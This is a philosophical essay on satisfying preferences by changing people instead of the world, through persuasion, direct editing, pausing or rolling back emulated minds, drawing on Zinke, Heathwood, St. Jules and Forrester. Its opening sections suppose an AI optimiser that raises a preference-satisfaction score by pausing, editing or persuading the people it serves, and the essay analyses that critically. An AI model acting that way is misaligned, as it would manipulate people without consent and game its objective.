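# Changing What People Want: Persuasion, Preference Modification, Pausing, Rollback and Consent

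## Satisfying a preference by changing the world or by changing the person

To have a preference is to want one thing to be so rather than another. Preferences here include desires, wishes and aims, from a taste for apples over bananas to the hope of finishing a life's work. A preference is satisfied when what the person wants is true. Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* states that a preference that p is satisfied if and only if p. The person need not know about it or feel anything. If a man wants his estranged daughter to be well and she is, his preference is satisfied even if he never hears news of her. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, a survey of the view that a good life consists in getting what one wants, gives the same condition as the standard one. Some philosophers doubt, however, that the father gains anything from a fact he never learns.

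A preference is satisfied when what a person wants matches how things are, so a mismatch can be fixed by changing either the world or what the person wants. In Zinke's example, Ann has a banana but wants an apple. Someone could give her an apple or get her to want the banana.

Philosophers discuss this under the name "direction of fit". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) compares beliefs to declarative sentences, which are true if they conform to the world as it is, and desires to imperatives, which are fulfilled by changes in the world. Philosophers dispute what this comparison literally means. It may be a claim about whether the mind or the world ought to change to match the other, or only about which tends to cause changes in the other. On the first reading, someone who changes Ann's wishes to match what is in the fruit bowl is treating a desire as if it were a mistaken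 belief.

The advice to change one's desires instead of the world is old. Epictetus, in *The Handbook*, tells his readers to wish for events to happen as they do happen. Descartes, in *Discourse on the Method*, resolved to change his desires rather than the order of the world, because he believed that only our own thoughts are wholly in our power. Both men were writing about a change that a person makes to himself and can give up if it goes badly. Cases in which somebody else changes a person's desires are harder.

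That somebody could be an optimising system, one that chooses whatever action scores best on a given measure, here preference satisfaction. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that most work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values, takes alignment with a person to mean maximising the satisfaction of that person's preferences. One of their objections is that this treats preferences as static and leaves it unclear what alignment means once they change. Preferences do change, and the system's own actions can change them, so the system can raise its score by changing the person as well as by changing the world.

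### Four ways of acting on the person

Suppose that Ruth wants to live in the village where she grew up, which has been under a reservoir for thirty years. She was content with her flat in the city until last spring, when she found a box of photographs and began to want to go back. No system can give her the village, but a system could still try to change what she wants.

- **Persuasion** changes what a person believes or wants by communicating with them. The system might tell Ruth that several of her old neighbours settled in a town nearby, and she might come to want to live there instead. If it does this through reasons she can assess, the persuasion is rational.
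- **Preference modification** acts on the brain or mind directly and gives no reasons. Ruth wakes up wanting her flat.
- **Pausing** stops her mental life for a time and keeps its state intact, so that it can resume.
- **Rollback** restores her to an earlier recorded state, called a snapshot. A snapshot from last winter contains no wish for the village.

Pausing, unlike persuasion, preference modification and rollback, leaves the wish as it was. Rollback removes the wish along with everything Ruth has learned and come to care about since the winter. It also works only if the world already matches what she wanted in the winter, and only until she opens the box again.

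Ruth may also have higher-order preferences, which are preferences about her own preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a man who wants to yell at a drunken reveller outside his window but also wants not to act on that desire. Harry Frankfurt, whose work started the modern discussion, held that the ability to form desires about our own desires makes us persons. Ruth might be glad to lose her longing for the village, or she might want to keep it. She might also be willing to let a friend talk her out of it but unwilling to take a drug that removes it.

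Persuasion is the only one of these means that can now target a particular wish with any precision. Drugs and brain stimulation can shift mood or appetite, and addictive drugs create powerful new desires, but nobody can replace one chosen wish in a human brain and leave the rest alone. General anaesthesia removes consciousness for some hours, but the brain keeps working, and nobody can stop a mind for a decade and restart it at the same thought. Nor can anyone record a living human brain in enough detail to restore the person from the record.

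Precise modification, long pauses and rollback would therefore mostly require a mind whose whole state a computer can store, such as an emulation, which is a person's brain reproduced as running software. St. Jules, in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, grants that brains are hard to manipulate reliably but thinks reprogramming will quite likely work on artificially conscious beings, including mind uploads, if such beings come to exist. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that it would not always be appropriate to apply current human norms to digital minds without change. The arguments do not depend on how soon any of this might happen. If it is a defect in a principle that it permits editing Ruth, it is a defect even if nobody has the technology to edit her.

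### Ten people and three scores

Suppose ten people are running (not paused), and each has one preference. Seven have what they want, and three, including Ruth, do not. A designer might have the system maximise the share of running people whose preference is satisfied, maximise the number of satisfied preferences, or minimise the number of running people whose preference is unsatisfied. All three goals could be described as satisfying people's preferences, but they can favour different actions once the system can act on the people themselves.

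| What the system does about the three | Share satisfied among people running | Number satisfied | Number unsatisfied among people running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 7 | 3 |
| Gives them what they want | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| Pauses them | 100% | 7 | 0 |
| Modifies their preferences | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| Persuades them successfully | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| Rolls them back to a state whose preferences the world already meets | 100% | 10 | 0 |

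Pausing is a perfect solution by the first and third scores and worthless by the second. Modification, successful persuasion and a well-chosen rollback are perfect by all three, just as giving people what they asked for is. The choice of score therefore determines which methods the system has a reason to use, and it is easy to make that choice without noticing.

Suppose the system deals with the three unsatisfied people one at a time. Pausing one leaves seven satisfied out of nine, or about 78%, while persuading one gives eight out of ten, or 80%. After two people the figures are 87.5% and 90%, and after three both are 100%. A system that maximises the share of people satisfied therefore has a slight reason to prefer persuasion for the first two steps, but none once all three people have been dealt with. If the system instead minimises the number unsatisfied, the two methods are equal at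 every step. Small practical differences would then decide between them, and pausing an emulated mind may be instant and certain, while persuasion takes time and can fail.

Pausing improves the scores because they are measured "among people running". Philosophers distinguish occurrent desires, which are playing some part in a person's mind at the moment, from standing desires, which are not. Ruth still has a standing desire for the village when she is in dreamless sleep, and the same seems true when she is paused with her state intact. If the designer counts the stored preferences of paused people, pausing the three leaves the scores at 70%, 7 and 3, which removes the incentive to pause them. Some philosophers hold that only occurrent desires are real desires, but a score based on their view could presumably be improved by sedating people as well.

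The same problem arises in population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes that contain different people. Wolff, discussing average utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average happiness, points out that executing the relatively miserable can raise the average. Pausing is milder because the person may come back, but this doesn't affect the calculation, even though it matters a great deal to her. The result also depends on whom one averages over. The classical form of the view includes all lives ever lived, while *Sum of Averages* proposes averaging over the people at each time and adding up the results. Even that proposal values a life by its whole course, whereas the share score measures only one moment, so a person drops out of it as soon as she stops running.

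Pausing people doesn't raise the number satisfied, but one can still inflate it by adding satisfied people. Wolff similarly notes that one can raise total happiness by creating people who are only slightly happy. In the example, copying one contented emulation raises the number satisfied from 7 to 8 and does nothing for Ruth. If the goal is instead to minimise the number unsatisfied, pausing all ten people does as well as pausing only the three who are unsatisfied, since both bring the number to zero. *Negative Average Preference Utilitarianism* (Chao, 2012) proposes a related theory, based on an average, as an answer to standard puzzles about population.

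Scoring everyone by the preferences they had at the start would stop all four means from raising the score, since Ruth's original wish would still count and would still be unsatisfied. But people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. Heathwood describes a man who wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but grows strongly averse to it as the day approaches. Plausibly, his present aversion should override the earlier wish, however long he held it, yet a system that scored him by his old preferences would keep pushing him to jump. To avoid that, the designer has to decide which changes of preference the score should follow and which it should ignore, and can't decide this by counting satisfied preferences.

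Another repair is to count higher-order preferences. Suppose Ruth and the other two also each want nobody to alter their wishes directly. Ten of the thirteen preferences are now satisfied, the original seven and these three. Modifying the three first-order wishes would satisfy three preferences but frustrate three others, so the edit gains nothing. However, counting higher-order preferences protects only people who have them, and a large enough gain elsewhere would outweigh frustrating them. It also fails against a system that edits the higher-order preferences first, a possibility that Zinke takes seriously.

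None of these scores includes a term for consent, so the table is the same whether Ruth asked for the change, refused it, or never heard of it. One could add such a term, but it would have to come from something other than the idea of satisfying preferences. Zinke suspects that the natural source is the value of autonomy, which has no natural place in a theory that counts only satisfaction.

### Benefit, legitimacy and agreement

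People who disagree about cases like Ruth's are often answering different questions: whether the change is good for her, whether someone wrongs her by making it, and whether she agreed to it.

It is already hard to settle whether creating a desire and then satisfying it benefits the person. Heathwood discusses a case of Derek Parfit's in which someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and you will always get one. A theory that adds up satisfied desires implies that your life goes better. Parfit thought that few people would accept the offer. One reply is to count only desires that a person wants to have, but this would seem to make the lives of animals, and of people who never reflect on their desires, worthless. Heathwood suggests instead that the addict's craving may be a mere disposition to seek the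 drug, without the drug genuinely appealing to the addict. That may well deal with the drug case, but it helps less with Ruth's, because a competent edit would make her flat truly appealing to her.

St. Jules goes further and denies that the edit has to be a benefit at all. His example, adapted from Richard Arneson, is a pill that would make a happily married philosopher abandon his spouse, friends and work for a life of contented reading, with higher well-being over his lifetime. If the man does not want the pill, St. Jules thinks taking it would be worse for him, because the attitudes that would approve of the result exist only if he takes it. This view relies on a distinction between satisfying preferences, which is worth doing, and creating satisfied preferences, which has no value for its own sake. Somebody who thinks that more well-being is always better for a person will reject the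 distinction and say that the man is wrong about his own good. The two sides disagree about whether preferences created by an act can help to justify it.

A legitimate preference change is one brought about without wronging the person changed, whether or not it benefits them. A doctor who secretly doses a morose patient into cheerfulness may do him good and still wrong him, while a friend who honestly makes the case for a career in medicine may lead someone into a miserable decade without wronging her. St. Jules is uneasy about constraints that forbid manipulating a person even when it would be better for her, and asks what purpose such a constraint serves if following it does her no good. The usual answer is that some decisions belong to a person whether or not she makes them well. Similarly, a neighbour who lets himself into Ruth's flat and cleans it has improved the flat, but she may still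 object that he came in without her permission.

Autonomy is governing one's life by one's own preferences and judgements. Valid consent is agreement that makes permissible what would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, reports that philosophers most often explain the power of consent by its role in promoting and protecting autonomy.

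Ruth's agreement does not settle whether a change to her preferences is legitimate either. Nobody needs her permission to mention that her old neighbours live in the next town, and if the remark changes her mind, she has no complaint. If the system edits her preferences after she has signed a form that misdescribes the procedure, she has a serious complaint even though she signed it. A system that can change what Ruth wants can also often change what she is willing to sign.

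## Editing a person's preferences directly

Some wishes can never come true, and it may be kinder to remove them than to leave someone living with them. Zinke imagines that your teenage daughter Ann longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that singing lessons can't fix. If you want her preferences to be satisfied, you will have to change them. Zinke suggests fostering an interest in painting or sport until Ann forgets about pop, or introducing her to punk. *Hidden Desires* (Yu, 2022) describes a man who strongly wants to be taller but can't grow. He would be much better off wanting the height he already has, so Yu thinks he has a self-interested reason to change the desire.

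In Zinke's other case, Ann has grown up and is planning her honeymoon with Ben. She wants the mountains and he wants the sea, but they can afford only one of the two and are set on going together. No trip satisfies them both unless one of them has a change of mind. A friend who cares about satisfying their preferences should therefore try to persuade Ann or Ben to want what the other wants.

The cases are persuasive partly because the methods are so mild. If Ann's parents buy her a box of paints, she may turn out to hate painting, and they would learn from her boredom that they had picked the wrong thing. If she takes to it, then painting suited something in her, and the old wish fades because she has found better things to do. A surgeon who cuts out the wish and installs one for painting also makes her like painting, whether or not it suits her, so nobody ever finds out if it was the wrong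 choice.

Surgery also allows solutions that no friend of the couple would consider. Ann and Ben each have a wish about the destination and a wish to travel together. A surgeon could make Ann love the sea, or he could replace both people's wish to travel together with a wish to travel alone. In the second case, Ann goes to the mountains and Ben goes to the sea. If two single trips cost no more than one trip for two, this satisfies all four wishes and is as good as the first operation by a count of satisfied preferences. Most people would call it a disaster, but they couldn't explain why by that count alone.

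It is less clear that the means of changing a preference matters to a person's own good. Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence*, argues that a self-interested person does just as well to adapt her desires to her circumstances as to adapt her circumstances to her desires. He starts from the philosopher Dale Dorsey's example of Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and needs only to take the last tests. Alternatively, she can take a pill that will permanently make her prefer to remain a pilot. Dorsey thinks taking the pill would be imprudent. In Heathwood's version there is no pill, but Faith would come to prefer remaining a pilot if she thought about the decision a little longer. He stipulates that the extra thought would give her no new information and no clearer picture of either life. It still seems wrong to say that she has more reason to sign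 up now than to go on thinking, though the two versions have the same structure.

Heathwood suspects that our reaction to the original case depends a good deal on our dislike of mind-altering pills, how long Faith has had her ambition, and our feeling that astronauts achieve more than pilots. His last version removes all three influences. In it, a man called Riesen has to paint his house white or grey. He now prefers white, would prefer grey if he thought for longer, and will be glad of whichever he picks, so it plainly doesn't matter which he chooses.

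Riesen's case shows that satisfying a new preference can be as good as satisfying an old one. But the case involves a preference about grey paint, and a long-held ambition may not be exchangeable in the same way. If it isn't, the example leaves out the kind of preference in dispute. Heathwood can fairly answer that Dorsey didn't rest his own argument on how long Faith had wanted to go. Faith and Riesen also make their own choices, whereas Ann's parents would be choosing the operation for her.

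### Changing the highest preference first

Many people would object to such an operation beforehand. Ann may want to be a pop star and also want nobody to change that wish. Zinke's example is a strong preference that no neuroscientist change her preference not to commit suicide today. An edit that satisfies one preference by frustrating a stronger one doesn't increase total preference satisfaction.

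Zinke replies that a competent editor starts with the highest-order preference. Before changing Ann's wish to be a pop star, the editor removes her wish that nobody change it. If another wish protects that one, the editor removes it first, and if the hierarchy has no top, the editor changes every level at once. Zinke says this violates no higher-order preference, because each has already changed by the time the one below it does. She grants that this would be hard to carry out, but she is asking which outcomes are good, not giving instructions.

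On Monday Ann wants nobody ever to remove her ambition. On Tuesday the surgeon deletes that protective wish, and on Wednesday he deletes the ambition. By Wednesday she no longer objects, but her wish on Monday was that nobody would do this on any day, including Wednesday. To say that the surgeon violated no preference, one has to hold that a preference counts only while the person still has it. Heathwood calls theories of this sort "concurrentist". They have attractions, since nobody owes an adult the toys he wanted at six, but they are disputed. *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* proposes a new account of the many cases in which a person gets what she wanted only after she has stopped wanting it. People who make wills evidently care about what happens after they have stopped wanting anything. Zinke's reply therefore needs a premise about when preferences count, which preference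 utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise preference satisfaction, doesn't supply by itself.

Even with that premise, the reply relies on a level at which Ann hasn't thought to object. Suppose a man promises not to read your letters unless you release him from the promise, then hypnotises you into releasing him. He could say he broke no promise, but you would probably feel he had broken it more thoroughly than if he had simply opened the letters.

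In a footnote, Zinke raises a remaining worry about preferences that refer to themselves. Somebody might want no interference with any of her preferences, including this one. Such a preference has no place in the hierarchy, so no editor can work from a level above it, and Zinke accepts that nobody could change it without violating it. She treats it as a curiosity, if the idea makes sense at all. But such preferences may be quite common, because a person who says "leave my mind alone" would hardly agree that the request itself was open to editing.

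Zinke answers that the satisfaction of all the other preferences might outweigh this one violation. The arithmetic is correct, because an editor that can create as many strong, satisfied preferences as it likes can outweigh any finite objection. A strict concurrentist could even deny that much of a violation occurs, because the wish ceases to exist the moment it is frustrated. So the self-referential wish protects Ann only if it has a weight that no sum of other preferences can exceed, or if it still counts after she has lost it.

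Yu tries to defend people like Faith without any such additions. He thinks the story leaves out desires that a realistic Faith would have, such as to keep the desires central to her identity, to avoid having her psychology changed artificially, and to live a meaningful life. Once these are counted, the pill and the space programme are no longer equally good for her under the standard theory. This plausibly describes most people, and it explains why the pill seems worse than thinking longer. But these desires are in the same brain as her career ambition, so a pill that can change the ambition could presumably also remove her desire not to be changed artificially.

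### The preference adjustment machine

Zinke doesn't think her reply to the higher-order objection makes all editing acceptable. She imagines a preference adjustment machine, which deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and then creates a preference of maximal strength for everything that is the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, Ann comes to want intensely that it be even. Once everybody is plugged in, they all want the world exactly as it is, and total satisfaction among existing people is as high as it can be. If only total satisfaction matters, we are obliged to plug in everyone, including ourselves.

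Zinke finds this hard to accept, and the rest of her paper is meant for readers who agree. It still troubles her if the machine may only alter the content of existing preferences, not create new ones. She concludes that preference utilitarianism needs a further rule to distinguish Ann's paints from the machine. Under her Preference Principle, which she offers as an illustration, we should satisfy people's actual preferences first and change them only if satisfying them is impossible, for instance because they are highly unrealistic or contradict one another.

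The principle keeps most of us out of the machine, since many of our preferences can be satisfied. It protects people much less when their wishes are impossible to satisfy. Ruth's village is under a reservoir, so the principle implies that we should change her longing for it, whether or not she wants to keep that longing. Elsewhere in the paper, Zinke describes Ben, who is starving to death, and assumes that we should give him food rather than make him want to die. But if no food can reach Ben, his wish to live is impossible to satisfy, and the principle as written implies that we should change that wish. A better principle could make an exception for him, but the exception would need a justification.

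Zinke doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify even the first half, the priority of actual preferences. If satisfaction is the only good, satisfying a preference that somebody installed this morning is worth as much as satisfying one the person has had since childhood. She thinks the same difficulty probably faces other proposals, such as allowing only deliberate adaptation or only changes that a person endorses on reflection, since they too rely on the value of autonomy.

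A utilitarian might try to justify the priority indirectly, on the grounds that editors make mistakes and that people who fear being edited stop trusting one another. In *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, St. Jules considers such reasons and suspects that they are good ones in practice. They would forbid nearly all the editing that anyone could now attempt, but they are weak against the machine, because it makes no mistakes and leaves nobody behind to be distrustful.

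### Judging a change by earlier or later desires

In *The Desire Machine*, published in *Analysis*, Forrester (2024) describes a similar device and asks whether entering it would be good for you. You go in, undergo "some minor neurosurgery", and come out wanting everything that actually happens. You go on living in the ordinary world, where nothing frustrates you any more. You also have no reason to change anything, and you slide into lethargy.

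Forrester models the desire machine on Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people a simulation of any life they like. The experience machine is a problem for hedonists, who hold that pleasure is the only thing good for a person. People who think that welfare consists in satisfied desires can say that the user wanted to write a novel and hasn't written one. They can't say this about the desire machine, because its users really do get what they want. They also can't rely on the distinction between mere craving and genuine attraction in *Which Desires Are Relevant To Well-being?* (Heathwood 2019), because people who leave the desire machine are genuinely attracted to whatever happens.

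The difficulty comes from a dilemma about all changes of desire. One could judge a change by the desires a person has before it. If I want coffee tomorrow morning, then by my present desires a future in which I no longer want coffee looks worse, because I will be less likely to get up and make it. Much the same goes for nearly any desire I might lose. It follows that children should never have let go of what they wanted at five. (Some present desires do favour change, as when a smoker wants to lose his craving, but they are too few to account for growing up.)

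The alternative is to judge a change by the desires a person has afterwards. Suppose someone could come to want either a trip to Mars or a woodworking hobby. They would approve of satisfying whichever desire they acquired, so the obvious tie-breaker is that the desire for woodworking is easier to satisfy. But if easily satisfied desires are better ones to acquire, then desires that the world already satisfies are the best of all, and the reasoning leads to using the machine. A designer faces the same dilemma when deciding whether a system should count the preferences a person had before a change or the ones they have after it.

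One answer is that desires should change only in ways that make them more coherent. A coherent person doesn't want both a thing and its opposite, doesn't want what she knows to be impossible, wants the means to her ends, and doesn't have desires she wishes she lacked. Growing up could then consist of many small steps, each of which makes sense given what the person already wants. The machine replaces all her desires at once, and the new ones are not a coherent extension of the old.

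*The Desire Machine* raises three objections. Beliefs become more coherent because observation keeps supplying material that the person did not choose, and it is unclear what plays that role for desires. Dorsey has suggested that the judgements we make about a life from the experience of living it could do so. But someone who has been through the machine would judge her life splendid, and in any case each of us has lived only one life.

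Coherence also seems to be the wrong standard. Forrester's adult desires don't coherently extend the ones he had at five, yet nothing went wrong. A person who wants nothing is coherent, and Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other desires. Ruth might also object that one of the rules forbids wanting what she knows to be impossible, so a coherent Ruth would already have given up the village.

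Finally, coherence could at most show that we ought not to enter the machine. It doesn't refute the claim that life after the machine contains more welfare because more of the person's desires are satisfied. Forrester finds it very odd to say that someone should, for her own sake, turn down the option that is better for her. Dorsey accepts something close to this, because he thinks that self-interested reasons come from goods that don't depend on the action under consideration. Heathwood agrees with Forrester that this is odd but draws the opposite conclusion, that people's reluctance to change their desires is a mistake. The disagreement is over which to trust more, the thought that the machine is bad for you or the thought that welfare consists only of satisfied desire.

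Forrester trusts the former and proposes changing the theory of welfare. Fear is fitting when its object is dangerous, and belief is fitting when it is true. Forrester proposes that desire is fitting when its object is desirable, and that a satisfied desire contributes more welfare the more fitting it is. If a person's satisfied desires have strengths s₁, s₂, … and degrees of fit f₁, f₂, … between 0 and 1, one could write her welfare as f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + …. Someone who leaves the machine wants every actual injustice to happen, and these desires are about as unfitting as desires can be. She also has no projects. Forrester concludes that the weighted sum is lower for her than for the person who never went in.

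The sum may not come out lower. Suppose Ann has 50 satisfied desires of strength 1 before the machine changes her, with an average fit of 0.8, so her welfare is 40. The machine then gives her a desire for every fact there is. A million of these desires, with an average fit of only 0.001, would add up to 1,000. To avoid this result, unfitting desires must count for nothing or count against her, but Forrester says only that they need not count for nothing. The weighting probably needs a cut-off, and setting one requires a further judgement about what is worth wanting.

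Forrester admits that the proposal gives up pure subjectivism, the view that nothing outside a person's own attitudes determines what is good for her. It departs from subjectivism only partly, because what is desirable can differ from one individual to another. For example, it is fitting for Forrester's dog, but not for Forrester, to want dog food. Still, under the proposal, how much Ann's satisfied desires are worth depends on something other than her actual desires.

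Anyone who wants to protect people from editors has reason to hesitate over this concession. Contentment with a decent flat is entirely fitting, so the theory gives no grounds for objecting to a careful edit to Ruth. It may even provide new grounds for editing. If a man's one great desire is to count blades of grass, and it is satisfied, his welfare is high by the unweighted count but low by the weighted one, so an editor could raise it by giving him better taste.

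### The drug and the pill

Derek Parfit's addictive drug, introduced in the previous section, is an edit that adds a desire and removes nothing. In his example, neither the injection nor the craving each morning is pleasant or painful, but the craving becomes very painful if an hour passes without a dose. You do not want to become an addict, and you always regret it afterwards, but both feelings are weaker than the cravings.

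Parfit aimed the addiction case at what he called summative theories, which add up all of a person's satisfied and unsatisfied desires. Suppose that your wish not to be an addict, together with all your later regret, has a strength of 100, and each morning's craving has a strength of 10. Over forty years there are about 14,600 mornings, so the drug satisfies desires with a total strength of 146,000 and frustrates desires with a strength of 100. Parfit preferred global theories, which count only preferences about one's life as a whole or a substantial part of it. Your global preference is for a life without the drug, and the number of mornings doesn't change that. Many social scientists hold that well-being consists in being satisfied with one's life. *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, argues that this view is a global desire theory.

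Appealing to global preferences works well in the drug case because the drug installs a craving but leaves your opinion of addiction untouched, so your wish not to become an addict turns into a wish for a cure. Richard Arneson's pill changes the opinion too. In his original example, a man devoted to his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking comes to desire only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. St. Jules replaces these new desires with contented reading, which makes the offer harder to dismiss as degrading. He also stipulates that the man would have had a happy life without the pill, that nobody deceives him, and that his gains exceed his losses on every general measure of subjective well-being. Those measures include global preferences, so after the pill the man approves of his life as a whole.

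St. Jules holds that newly created attachments can't make up for the loss of the man's existing ones. If he cares more about his own well-being than about Sam, his spouse, and his other attachments combined, he may take the pill. If he prefers to honour those attachments, the pill is worse for him. John Rawls used the term "bare persons" for people who would accept any new aims and drop any loyalty in return for greater satisfaction. St. Jules asks whether we can really cherish someone we would give up for greater satisfaction.

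St. Jules doesn't think the man who refuses the pill is neglecting his future interests, as a teenager who won't save is. The teenager will want the money later whether or not he saves it, but the man will never have the desires that would have made him glad he took the pill. If he did take it, he wouldn't wish to go back. But one can imagine a second pill that reverses the first, and once he was back with Sam and his bicycle, remembering everything, he could judge the first pill a mistake. He would approve of each state while in it, so his approval is poor evidence that somebody should have put him there.

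The argument has the same form as an old argument in population ethics about whether it could be acceptable to kill people and replace them with happier ones. St. Jules regards killing and replacing someone as the extreme case of changing their attitudes, in which nothing of the original person survives. The standard objection to replacement is that we should make people happy but have no reason, for their sake, to create happy people. St. Jules applies the same idea to desires when he distinguishes satisfying preferences from creating satisfied ones.

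### How much replacement to accept

Replacing a person's preferences sometimes looks sensible, which makes it hard to rule out altogether. Yu describes someone who wants to be a violinist but has no talent for music and a great talent for engineering. This person would be poor and miserable as a violinist and happy as an engineer, so Yu thinks they have some reason to replace the ambition. He says the same of a diner who likes Japanese food and has never tried Burmese food, but would come to want it far more. A defender of existing preferences can explain both cases without counting desires the person does not yet have, since the aspiring violinist already wants to pay the rent and the diner already wants to enjoy dinner.

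Heathwood gives a case that this explanation can't account for. Steven has severe depression, and either of two drugs would cure him completely. Drug C would also make him prefer cold weather, and Drug W would make him prefer warm weather. He will spend the rest of his life in cold Fargo, North Dakota. He doesn't care now about the weather, or about whether he will later like the climate he lives in. Clearly he should take Drug C, and the only reason to choose it over Drug W is a preference that Drug C itself will create.

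This is a serious problem for anyone who counts only preferences that will exist whatever we choose. It is less serious for someone who thinks that creating a frustrated preference is bad and creating a satisfied one is neutral. On that view, Drug W harms Steven by giving him a wish for sunshine that he can't satisfy in Fargo, while Drug C does him no harm. But the view also implies that acquiring a new love of any kind is at best neutral, and most people who have fallen for a person or a subject would say it made their lives much better.

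A compromise gives weight both to a person's existing attachments and to how satisfied the person would be. On this view, the man offered Arneson's pill could lose overall from a small improvement in well-being but benefit from one above some threshold. St. Jules mentions this hybrid but rejects it because, above the threshold, it still imposes on the man a standard he doesn't share. Others will find it close to what they already believe. Many parents would let a child outgrow a hopeless ambition but would be appalled if the child stopped caring about them, however well it worked out. The hybrid allows for this difference, but nobody has said how to set the threshold, and a being that can edit minds easily could offer gains large enough to exceed almost any threshold.

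St. Jules accepts one kind of replacement without any threshold. A reader of his essay asked why people may change their own preferences by practice when others may not change them. St. Jules answered that people who practise usually want the change already, so it satisfies a preference they have. For example, if Ruth tries to love her flat, she is acting on her own wish. Her landlord's wish that she love it may give him a reason to change her preference, but St. Jules denies that this would make the change good for Ruth.

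## Pausing a person and restoring an earlier state

Pausing an emulated person or restoring an earlier state takes much less skill than editing one of their wishes. Anyone who can stop a program and copy a file could do both without understanding anything in the file. Editing a wish requires finding it in the mind and changing it without damaging anything else.

Hospitals already come close to pausing people. For some complicated operations, surgeons cool the patient's body to protect the brain, then stop the blood flow completely. *Killed by Bad Philosophy* imagines a doctor explaining beforehand that all communication between neurons stops at 10 °C, and that the surgeons use this to test whether the brain is cold enough. The patient asks whether this means being dead for an hour, and the doctor admits that it will meet most of the legal requirements. Yet families don't treat the patient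 as dead. The patient's memories, character and wishes remain in the structure of the brain, and everyone expects the patient to recover.

Involuntary sedation is closer to what a system might do to Ruth than an ordinary anaesthetic, which patients have usually agreed to. Suppose a delirious man in intensive care tries to pull out his breathing tube, and the staff sedate him although he is gesturing at them to stop. Most people accept this because he doesn't know where he is, he will die without the tube, the drug will wear off, and he can complain to the hospital afterwards. If he were lucid and in no danger, sedating him against his will would be an assault.

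Suspended animation would extend the hour-long pause used in surgery to decades. Cryonics organisations already freeze people shortly after death in the hope that somebody will one day revive them, though nobody knows whether enough of the brain survives the process. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, finds it natural to compare restarting a preserved brain to waking a person from a long coma, so that the original person survives. Bostrom and Shulman use the same comparison for a human who continues as an emulation. If the comparison holds, a pause threatens neither memory nor character, and what the person loses is mostly in the world around her.

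### What a pause takes away

Suppose Ruth is an emulation who doesn't age, and a system pauses her for ten years. She loses none of her own time, because she has as much life ahead of her afterwards as she had before. But her sister has gone from seventy to eighty, some of her old neighbours have died, and her friends have got used to managing without her. Some of her wishes also depended on timing. If she wanted to dance at her nephew's wedding in June, she still wants to when she wakes, but it's too late. A pause therefore doesn't change what someone wants, but it can make some of those wants impossible to satisfy.

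Pausing Ruth also takes away her chance to object. A pause hurts less than prison, and many people would choose it over a ten-year sentence because they wouldn't lose ten years of their own lives. But it gives other people more control over her than prison would. A prisoner can write letters, appeal, and count the days. While she is paused, Ruth can't ask why the system paused her or notice if the promised year turns into five.

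Slowing a mind down can have much the same effect as pausing it. *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* is fiction written as a legal document from 2040. It sets the terms on which strangers may run copies of an emulated man called LoadBear, and it lets the owner of a copy run it as slowly as they like. At a thousandth of normal speed, the copy would experience less than four days in a decade. The owner must give the copy uncensored access to an outside body, such as the Government of Canada, but at that speed a letter of complaint that normally takes an hour to write would take six weeks. A score that counts only running people would still include the copy, so a ban on pausing that ignored speed would achieve little.

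### Whether a paused person's preferences count

If an owner no longer wants his LoadBear, the FAQ recommends pausing and storing him rather than deleting him. It adds that the owner should at least suspend interest and payments on LoadBear's debts until he is running again. That advice makes sense only if a person can have interests while paused. Most people think coma patients have interests too. A nephew who sells his unconscious uncle's house wrongs his uncle at the time of the sale, before the uncle wakes up.

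Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for the treatment of virtual animals. According to BioEdge's summary, we should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. If we extended this principle to people and to stopped emulations, we would treat a paused person as we would if she were in a coma.

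But a paused mind and a snapshot are both stored records of a mind's state, so if the preferences in one count, the preferences in the other might seem to count as well. Ruth with ten annual backups would then have eleven sets of preferences, ten of them out of date, and anyone could give their wishes more weight by saving more often. In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg raised the related question of whether inactive backup copies would be entitled to a share of the original person's property.

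One could say that a stored state's preferences count only if no later state of the same person is running. While Ruth is awake, last winter's backup is a record of what she used to want. During a pause, the stored file is the latest version of her, so its preferences are hers. This rule gives the usual answers and prevents people from gaining extra weight for their preferences by making backups. Surprisingly, though, if a rollback leaves an earlier state running and a later one in storage, the stored state's preferences could still count.

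### A pause without an end

Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and always stops a person's experience and identity irreversibly. An indefinite pause also stops experience, but someone could still reverse it.

The value of a pause to the person depends on whether anyone ever restarts her. Suppose that each year her file has a 1% chance of being lost through a fault, a bankruptcy or a war. She then has about a 37% chance of still existing after a century and less than a 1% chance after five centuries. A pause with no end date will probably end in her death unless somebody has both the duty and the money to restart her. If death is bad because it deprives people of the life they would have had, a pause that never ends is exactly as bad for her, because she gets no further life in either case.

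Someone who pauses a person and keeps the file has still done something different from a murderer, who can't give his victim anything back. He is more like a kidnapper, who has a continuing duty to release his captive. It matters that he can still do so, but each day he doesn't is a further wrong.

Bostrom and Shulman apply similar reasoning to existing AI systems, whose moral status is uncertain. They recommend storing enough information about the most advanced ones to reconstruct them, and preferably the full state of each running instance at termination, so that later generations could revive them and improve their lives. They suggest that spending about 0.1% of the systems' running costs on storage might be reasonable. Storage would also make it possible to compensate systems later if developers had to restrict them for safety. The larger expense of reviving the systems and giving them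 a life would still lie ahead.

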